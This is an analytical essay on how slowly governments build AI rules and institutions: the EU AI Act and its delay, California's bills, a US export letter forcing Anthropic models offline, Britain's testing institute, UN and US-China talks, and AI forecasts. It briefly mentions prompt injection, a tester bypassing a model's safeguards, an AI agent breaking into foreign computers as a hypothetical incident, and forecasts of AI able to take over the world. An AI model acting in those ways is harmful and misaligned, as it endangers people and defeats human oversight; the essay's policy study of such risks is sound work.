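A treaty may have no effect even after it enters into force. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, led a 2022 review in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences of research on what treaties achieve. Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Only treaties on trade and finance had generally achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had not, and some may have done harm.

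The team also checked whether a treaty's design made a difference. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature associated with better results. YFile, York University's news site, gives financial penalties and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Governments tend to accept those procedures more readily than penalties, so a treaty that needs penalties to work may take longer to negotiate.

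The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record of any treaty in the review. Studies found more child labour and worse human rights practices after countries joined, and no improvement in health. Yet it took effect in just over nine months, making it one of the fastest treaties in KEI's table. How quickly a treaty enters into force is therefore a poor measure of its success.

One reason for caution about the review is that researchers have measured the effects of very few of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. They also can't easily tell what members would have done without a treaty, especially one that nearly every country has joined. Mathieu Poirier, who led the review with Hoffman, suggested to YFile that repressive governments may join human rights treaties to win diplomatic favour. If so, bad practices could lead to membership as well as result from it.

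Some effects may also come before a treaty takes legal force. The studies found smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force, and Hoffman thinks successful treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal. Governments can start changing their behaviour during negotiations, as many did with CFCs before the Montreal Protocol took effect. Measuring the lag up to entry into force overstates it for a treaty like that. If members sign a treaty but don't change their behaviour, the lag continues after entry into force, with no end date.

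### Which stages the numbers cover

Most of these samples fall in the middle of the four-stage sequence, where governments leave dated documents behind.

| Stage | What researchers have timed | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the risk | Selected histories only | Unknown |
| Making policy and designing the rule | US rules, from first announcement to final text | 1 to 8 years, depending on the agency |
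| Designing an agreement between states | Trade talks that succeeded | About 2 years |
| Creating institutions, to legal founding | Treaties, from signature or adoption to legal force | About 2 to 4 years, with many never finished |
| Creating institutions, from founding to first operation | No sample | Unknown |

The American figures combine policy and design because an agency decides what to require while it drafts the text. They also leave out most of the last stage, since OSHA and the others already had inspectors, offices and budgets. A new agency would have to obtain these first.

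For treaties, the largest gap comes before the formal talks. According to a record on openparliament.ca, a Canadian official told members of parliament that governments first discussed an arms trade treaty between 2000 and 2002. Another ten years of work followed before intensive negotiations in 2012 and 2013. A study that timed only those negotiations would understate how long the treaty took.

Filling the gaps with guesses and adding up the column would not give the median time for the whole process, because medians do not add. For example, if two independent stages each take one year in two-thirds of cases and ten years in the other third, the median for each stage is one year. But both stages take one year in only four cases out of nine, so the median for the whole process is 11 years, not two. Even a modest risk of a long delay at each stage can make the median total much longer than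 the sum of the stage medians.

The average times for each stage can be added together only if the samples are alike and include unfinished cases. These samples mix American safety rules with trade and investment deals, which few people would choose as models for controlling a dangerous technology. The stages can also affect each other. If negotiators spend part of a long negotiation winning over likely opponents at home, hurrying them could move the delay to parliament.

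Nobody seems to have measured, for a large number of institutions, how long it takes to get from legal founding to first real operation. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about five years, from its statute in 1957 to its first inspections around 1962. Many international bodies publish annual reports that should contain the dates, but someone would have to decide what counts as real operation for each body.

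## AI rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company took its two most powerful AI models offline. The European Union's main duties for risky uses of AI are due to apply in December 2027, nearly ten years after its first AI strategy. Neither needed a treaty with anyone else, but the Commerce Department was using a power it already had, while the EU was building a new system across 27 countries.

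### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its first AI strategy in April 2018. The European Parliament had called for a European AI agency in 2017, and did so again in 2019 (Stix, 2021, *Foundations for the future*). In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that would divide the work among national authorities, private bodies that certify products and a coordinating board. Parliament and the member governments adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

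The proposal set out powers, members and penalties in one document, so it counts as a full blueprint under the dating rules. It came three years before the first binding decision, so design preceded policy. The law took three years and three months to go from proposal to legal force, which is not slow for a large EU law. The EU's data protection regulation took more than four years to go from proposal to adoption.

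### A model with no set use

The 2021 proposal based its duties on an AI system's intended use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. This approach works badly for a general-purpose model, which can sort job applications, write poems or find flaws in software. The company that trains the model doesn't know how its customers will use it, and a customer that turns it into a hiring tool doesn't have the information to document how it was trained.

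Member governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT. A draft from November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed on a common position that left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk duties should apply to these systems. Parliament added separate duties for such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, and negotiators settled the dispute in December.

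The final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Their makers must document them, give information to companies that build on them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can change that threshold itself unless Parliament or the member governments object within three months, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits without a new treaty.

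The redesign took about a year and probably delayed the Act by months at most, because negotiators were still arguing over much of the rest. It also caused political problems for people who mainly wanted rules for advanced models. Leicht (2024) writes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that they had to help save the whole bill at the last minute. That tied them to a coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties.

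The duties for general-purpose models were added to the draft late but took effect before the high-risk duties. They have applied since 2 August 2025, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation. They concern a small number of companies and have one main supervisor, the AI Office, which the Commission set up internally in January 2024, before the Act passed. The high-risk duties concern far more companies and depend on authorities in every member country. The number of bodies that had to be ready affected the timing more than the order in which the duties entered the draft.

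### Putting off the high-risk duties

Those authorities were not ready in time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months. Its preamble attributes this to delays in setting up national authorities and in producing the technical standards that specify how companies can comply. The standards were late even though the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to start work in May 2023, more than a year before the Act took effect.

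| Applies from | Rule | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on uses such as social scoring | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 |
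| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Same |

The EU passed the postponement much faster than the Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) approved the final text on 16 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

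The delay will have permanent effects, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

The same regulation added the bans on sexual images. The European Union says it added them because "nudification" apps had spread since lawmakers adopted the Act. So the Act fell behind the technology twice, once during drafting and once within two years of taking effect. The second correction took little more than a year from the Commission's proposal to the start of the bans, probably because few politicians wanted to defend such apps.

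### California's two attempts

California's lawmakers decided on each of two AI bills within a year of its introduction. Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, even if they weren't used in risky settings.

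Senate Bill 53 followed in January 2025. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. If both bills count as one effort, California took just under two years to get from a first draft to a working law, which was milder than the first bill.

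The federal government began acting against such laws before this one took effect. According to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), President Trump issued an order on 11 December 2025 that told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. The order also sought to withhold about $21 billion in broadband money from states with such laws. A Justice Department task force opened in January to challenge state laws in court but had filed no cases by March. New York's governor signed a similar law on frontier models eight days after the order.

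### A letter at 5:21 p.m.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 2 June Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for examining such models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*). The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. On 8 June the legal site Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any licensing scheme without a plausible basis in statute.

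Four days later the Commerce Department, relying on a 2018 statute, told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra safeguards). Its letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. After two weeks the department let named organisations use Mythos again. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

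The department could act this quickly because most of the work was already done:

1. Congress had passed the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department require licences for exports of sensitive technology.
2. The department's rules already treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.
3. The department could skip the usual public comments by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

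Officials therefore had to make only one new decision, about two months after Anthropic's announcement. Stix had observed that governments tend to respond to unexpected events with the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than building new ones.

However, those texts may not fit, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they did here. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied to foreigners of every nationality. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights. The department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A company sued over the order on 23 June. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access,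 which suggests that its members thought existing law did not.

There was also no agreed way to settle the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell who was right, and other developers did not know what might lead to a similar letter. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

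Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists what outsiders still did not know: which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes Trump. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the center published in August, he warns that a president could use secret approvals to reward friends and punish enemies. He wants Congress to require disclosure and let companies appeal to the courts.

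Conner accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Amodei had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. De Mooy also considers review before release reasonable in principle. She points out that older export rules published clear thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their testing methods classified. An emergency may justify acting before rules are written, but it does not explain why the framework was still secret in October.

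### Testers without powers

Britain set up a new AI body in less time than California took to pass a law, because it gave the body no legal powers. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023. It grew out of a government task force that was already hiring researchers. By February 2024 the institute was testing models, and in May it published results for five of them. The institute took about four months to go from announcement to first tests, while the International Atomic Energy Agency took about five years to go from legal founding to first inspections.

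Leicht argues that such bodies are easier to create than rules because they impose few costs on companies, so few people organise to stop them. He adds that the expertise they build up can give their advice weight in a crisis. He thinks that supporters of AI safety should have put more of their early effort into institutes and less into binding laws.

But the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and since 2026 its access has also depended on the US government. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the institute until American officials judged them secure. Anthropic did not share its latest version of Mythos with the institute. The Americans reversed the policy in October after British lobbying.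 Asked how long the restored access would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic.

A British law could require companies to submit models sold in Britain for testing, although a developer might respond by launching elsewhere first. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models. In October 2026 some politicians were still pressing the government for stricter regulation.

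### Ninety events, nine endings

Failure First, a project on the safety of AI-controlled robots, has tried to measure delays like these. Its Governance Lag Index lists 90 AI failures and weaknesses from 2013 to early 2026. For each, it records when somebody first documented the problem, when a voluntary framework first covered it, when a binding law did, and when some authority could enforce that law. The lag is the time from the first date to the last.

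Only nine of the 90 events have an enforcement date. Their median lag is 2,032 days, or about five and a half years, and the range is 65 to 3,008 days. The shortest lag followed a near-miss between a self-driving Waymo car and a school bus. The US road safety agency already had the power to order recalls, so it needed no new law.

The index's coding is debatable, as shown by its longest lag, which is for COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and the index dates enforcement to 2024 without naming the authority. That date may refer to the EU AI Act, which took effect that year, but the Act does not govern American courts, and its duties for such tools will not apply even in Europe until December 2027.

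Another example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. In the index, the time from the first report in September 2022 to a binding law is 873 days, ending in February 2025, when the EU's first bans began to apply. But the index defines this step as the date of enactment, which was in 2024, and the bans do not mention prompt injection.

The project built the dataset itself, and its median comes from nine cases, so recoding two or three could change it. The median also leaves out the 81 events without an enforcement date, which probably makes the typical lag look too short, as leaving out unfinished trade talks does. But some of those events may never need a rule of their own, and Bennett Moses would ask whether existing law on product safety or fraud already covers them.

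The project also compares its median with the one to three years that aviation regulators take to approve a new type of aircraft. That comparison is unfair because the aviation figure is how long an existing regulator takes to judge a product, while the AI figure includes the time to pass a law and create a regulator. A closer match for aircraft approval would be the Waymo recall, which took about two months.

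### Lag or choice?

The index counts every day without enforcement as lag, but governments sometimes finish a rule and then reject or remove it. Newsom could have signed California's first bill in 2024 but rejected it. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the export control list, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. About a year later, the Trump administration used a letter to control two models. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former adviser to Biden, blamed the confusion that followed on officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not prepared or hired any of the experts they needed.

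American policy kept changing direction after June, and slow procedures cannot explain such fast reversals. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising safety checks and outside audits. Trump described this approach as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Ten days later his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

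The European delay has both political and practical causes. It is part of a political campaign to simplify rules, for which the Commission has proposed ten packages after EU leaders called for them, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. But even if every politician had wanted the high-risk duties to start in August 2026, companies would still have lacked standards to follow and, in some countries, an authority to supervise them. National governments could have set up their authorities sooner, so the standards are a better example of real lag. Someone had to work out how to test for bias or robustness in products as different as lifts and hiring software.

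Some decisions to wait were also reasonable at the time, because nobody knew how soon the dangers would appear. In December 2024 Leicht said that models that could assist large-scale cyberattacks did not yet exist. He warned that laws against future dangers impose costs immediately but bring benefits only later. He also thought that people who raised early alarms about AI-designed pathogens had lost credibility when evidence suggested the risk was still limited. Anthropic announced Mythos sixteen months later, in April 2026. That was enough time for California to pass a law or for Britain to open a testing institute, but less than half the time the EU took to turn its proposal into law.

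## International AI bodies and talks

Governments can set up an international forum on AI in a few months, as they have since 2023 with a series of summits, a network of testing institutes and a dialogue between the United States and China. Binding rules are taking much longer. Outside the EU, no treaty written specifically for AI is in force, although work on one began in 2019 and diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

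### A treaty with one party

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In 2019 it asked a committee to study whether an AI treaty was feasible, and in 2022 a second committee began to negotiate one. The EU and 11 states outside the Council, including the United States, took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Foreign ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September. Parties to the treaty must keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and give people a way to complain when an AI system violates their rights.

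The negotiators argued most about whether the duties should cover private companies. The United States, with some support from other governments, wanted them to apply only to public authorities unless a country chose to go further. The European Commission wanted companies covered too. In the compromise, the duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. Each country must also address the risks from other companies, but it can choose how and must declare its choice.

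The declarations so far differ in how they treat companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, so the treaty adds little for companies in Europe.

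Web pages conflict on whether the treaty is in force. The Council of Europe lists the EU as the only party, and France has not signed in its own name. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch register showed 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the EU on 15 May. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, wrongly listed Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified the treaty and wrongly gave 1 November 2025 as its starting date.

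The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Its 27 countries make up most of the Council's membership, but none has signed separately. The three member ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 15 other members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Britain.

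If enough countries ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, almost three years after its adoption. Most of the treaties outside intellectual property in KEI's comparison took effect sooner after adoption, although they typically needed far more ratifications.

Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet regularly and report on what they have done, but there will be no court and no penalties. Governments may exempt work that protects their national security, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

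### Twelve years on autonomous weapons

Military AI has its own forum under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that, once a person activates them, can choose and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know exactly what such a weapon will hit, or when. The general laws of war already apply to these weapons, and the dispute is over whether specific bans and limits are also needed.

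Diplomats first met informally to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A formal group of government experts has met since 2017. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the experts agreed on elements of possible rules but not on whether they should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting formal negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international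 'killer robots' pact* reports.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons produced a two-year mandate for experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

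The experts have drafted much of the content of possible rules, but governments have not decided whether to be bound by any. The talks have taken twelve years partly because it is hard to say how much human control is enough for weapons that keep changing. That difficulty does not explain why governments that could agree on elements of the rules then argued over a verb.

Even if the talks succeed, a new protocol would not take effect for years. A protocol to this convention takes effect six months after 20 countries have accepted it. Governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. If they adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratified it at the same speed, it would take effect in the autumn of 2031, more than 17 years after the first meeting.

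The laser protocol also shows that consensus can produce an early ban, since governments agreed to it before blinding lasers were in wide military use. But they banned only lasers designed to blind people permanently, which few armed forces thought they needed. Many armed forces want autonomous weapons, and some already use weapons with autonomous functions.

Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. Canada began this process for landmines in October 1996, after consensus talks had produced only partial limits, and governments signed a full ban 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could probably attract many signatures, since 163 states backed an October 2026 UN resolution calling for negotiations. This would be quicker than waiting for consensus, but the countries with the most advanced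 weapons could ignore the treaty.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has avoided this problem by creating bodies that impose no duties. In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI, which delivered its final report in September 2024. The body found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments.

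Governments committed to both that same month in the non-binding Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. On 12 February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate called the panel an overreach and said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

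The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. It warned that policymakers need scientific evidence but may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is another example of the Collingridge dilemma. The panel also found that there are already more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines for AI, but that people rarely test whether they work (WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026)).

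The panel's job is to review existing research, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel cannot make a company hand over a model or its test results, so if developers keep their most important findings private, it will have trouble learning about new dangers before the public does.

Bradley McNeil makes a different criticism in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026). The panel has a strictly scientific mandate, but McNeil argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political. He thinks the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable and so encourages poorer countries to depend on the few companies whose power the panel warns about. Even when a panel can settle what the evidence shows about a danger, governments will still have to decide how much danger to accept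 in return for growth.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, which show that participants' priorities differ widely. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and expertise. Most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). More evidence that some models are dangerous would not by itself change the priorities of a government that worries mainly about its country's lack of access to good models.

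Disagreement over the UN's role grew in November. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The vote was much closer than the one in winter, when the panel won 117 votes. The United States and the EU objected to the draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so its objection to this draft does not mean it now opposes the panel.

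### Summits and testing institutes

Britain announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed an international scientific report led by Bengio. An interim version was ready by the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

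The theme changed in February 2025, when France called its summit the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment and access. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Hosts could arrange these summits quickly because they needed nobody's permission, which also left each new host free to change the theme.

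The testing institutes have lasted better. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their national institutes, and the network first met six months later in San Francisco. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot order a developer to submit a model. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), by the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the network one of the summits' most tangible results and proposes connecting it with the UN panel. This link could give the panel evidence it cannot collect itself, but China does not belong to the network.

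### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China then announced that the two leaders had agreed to start an AI dialogue, but the United States did not immediately issue a similar statement (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*).

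The White House confirmed the dialogue when Xi came to Washington in September. The two governments also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue is officially called the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the talks are not limited to systems that surpass humans.

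A warning channel needs more than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, lists the missing parts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*:

- a domestic system in each country that makes major AI companies report serious incidents
- an agreed threshold for telling the other government
- technical staff to run the channel.

The White House took a step towards the first of these in October, when its AI task force said developers must report security incidents. A likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country without authorisation.

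In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which was working ten weeks later. The AI channel was also ten weeks old in early December 2026, but neither government appears to have announced that it was working. The comparison is a little unfair, because the leaders in 1963 would recognize a crisis, whereas an AI company may be the only party that knows about an incident and may prefer to keep quiet.

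Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In public, Xi called more generally for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Without a text, it is unclear what counts as a major operation, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in seconds counts as involved.

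### How far each has got

| Process | Start | Result by early December 2026 | Time taken | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Announced June 2023 | First summit, November 2023 | 5 months | None | Operating |
| Network of institutes | Agreed May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months | None | Operating |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed May 2026 | Established by September 2026 | 4 months | None | Early operation |
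| US–China incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | No announced start | 10 weeks so far | None | Design |
| UN panel and dialogue | Advisory body, October 2023 | First report and first meeting, July 2026 | 2 years 9 months | None | Operating |
| Council of Europe convention | Preparatory committee, 2019 | Adopted May 2024, one ratification | About 7 years so far | Binding once in force | Creation |
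| Autonomous weapons | First talks, May 2014 | Mandate to develop an instrument by 2028 | 12½ years so far | None yet | Policy, with design under way |

None of the processes already operating can force anyone to do anything. The only finished text that imposes legal duties has been awaiting ratification for more than two years. The UN bodies took longer to set up than the summits, partly because all 193 member states had a say in creating them.

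Few of these processes have their own published budget, so spending is hard to compare. Host governments pay for the summits, and diplomats with other duties do much of the work in the talks. National institutes have the clearest funding. Besides Britain's £100 million, Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors around the world, spends more than €400 million a year.

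### Can a patchwork grow into a regime?

One view is that international AI bodies are developing normally, because international institutions usually start weak. Finlay compares the UN's efforts with the creation in 1944 of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced a patchwork of national rules and helped make flying safe. A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, also calls the long-term prospects for cooperation between China and the United States promising. The histories of other institutions support this view. The nuclear agency began with small reactors, and the loose Financial Stability Forum became a stronger board within months of the 2008 crash.

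The aviation example offers only limited reassurance about AI. Governments founded the international aviation organisation 41 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. They also had a strong reason to join, since an airline cannot fly abroad unless other countries let its planes land. An AI developer can serve foreign customers over the internet without permission from any international body.

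The rival view is that the main powers do not want an international regime with authority over them. American officials have said they do not want the UN to have such authority, and Trump said in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Other powers tend to support the forums that require the least of them. Russia sponsored the resolution in favour of the UN dialogue in the same month that it opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. China has taken two positions, neither of which requires it to let foreigners inspect its models. It wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, according to Mills, and Xi has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai.

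Trump's own statements complicate this view. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". So the United States may accept some limits if it can negotiate them directly with the one rival it takes seriously. In the same week, it accepted human control of major military operations in a conversation with Xi and resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The two subjects are not identical, but the understanding with Xi is unwritten, so each leader can decide what it means.

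If this is an early phase, the weak arrangements should be getting stronger, and some are. The UN has gone from temporary advisers to a standing panel, and the weapons experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument rather than only discuss one. American and Chinese officials, who had met only once, now have a dialogue meant to continue. But the summits have moved away from catastrophic risk, and no country has yet ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on its own account. Governments are discussing and studying AI more, but they have taken on almost no new duties.

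Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September agreements may be close to the most that US-China relations can support, VOA reports. He thinks America's lead is too small for China to stop trying to catch up. The incident channel is a good test of his view, because a timely warning would help both governments without requiring either to slow down its companies. If they cannot agree on which incidents to report, they probably won't accept inspections of each other's laboratories.

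## Whether the stages fit the time available for AI

An incident channel that takes months to set up is a problem only if governments are short of time. In the four-stage argument, *T* is the time available before AI's effects become too severe or too entrenched to undo. If *T* ends in about 2040, even a process as slow as the ozone treaties could finish in time, since credible warnings about AI are already several years old. If it ends in 2030, few past international rules would have been quick enough, and most of those few relied on an existing body.

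### What the forecasters are predicting

AI forecasts from the second half of 2026 differ by a decade or more, partly because they are about different events. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gave his forecast in an interview on 2 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later he hosted Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Both discussed an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

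| Forecaster | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it wanted to, and that at least doubles the speed of science and technology | Median 2038, with an 80% range from about 3 years to over 100 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
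| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | The same explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In one case, an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions. Ord replies that AI can prove things but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change improves its models. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas is useful there even if it produces no new theory.

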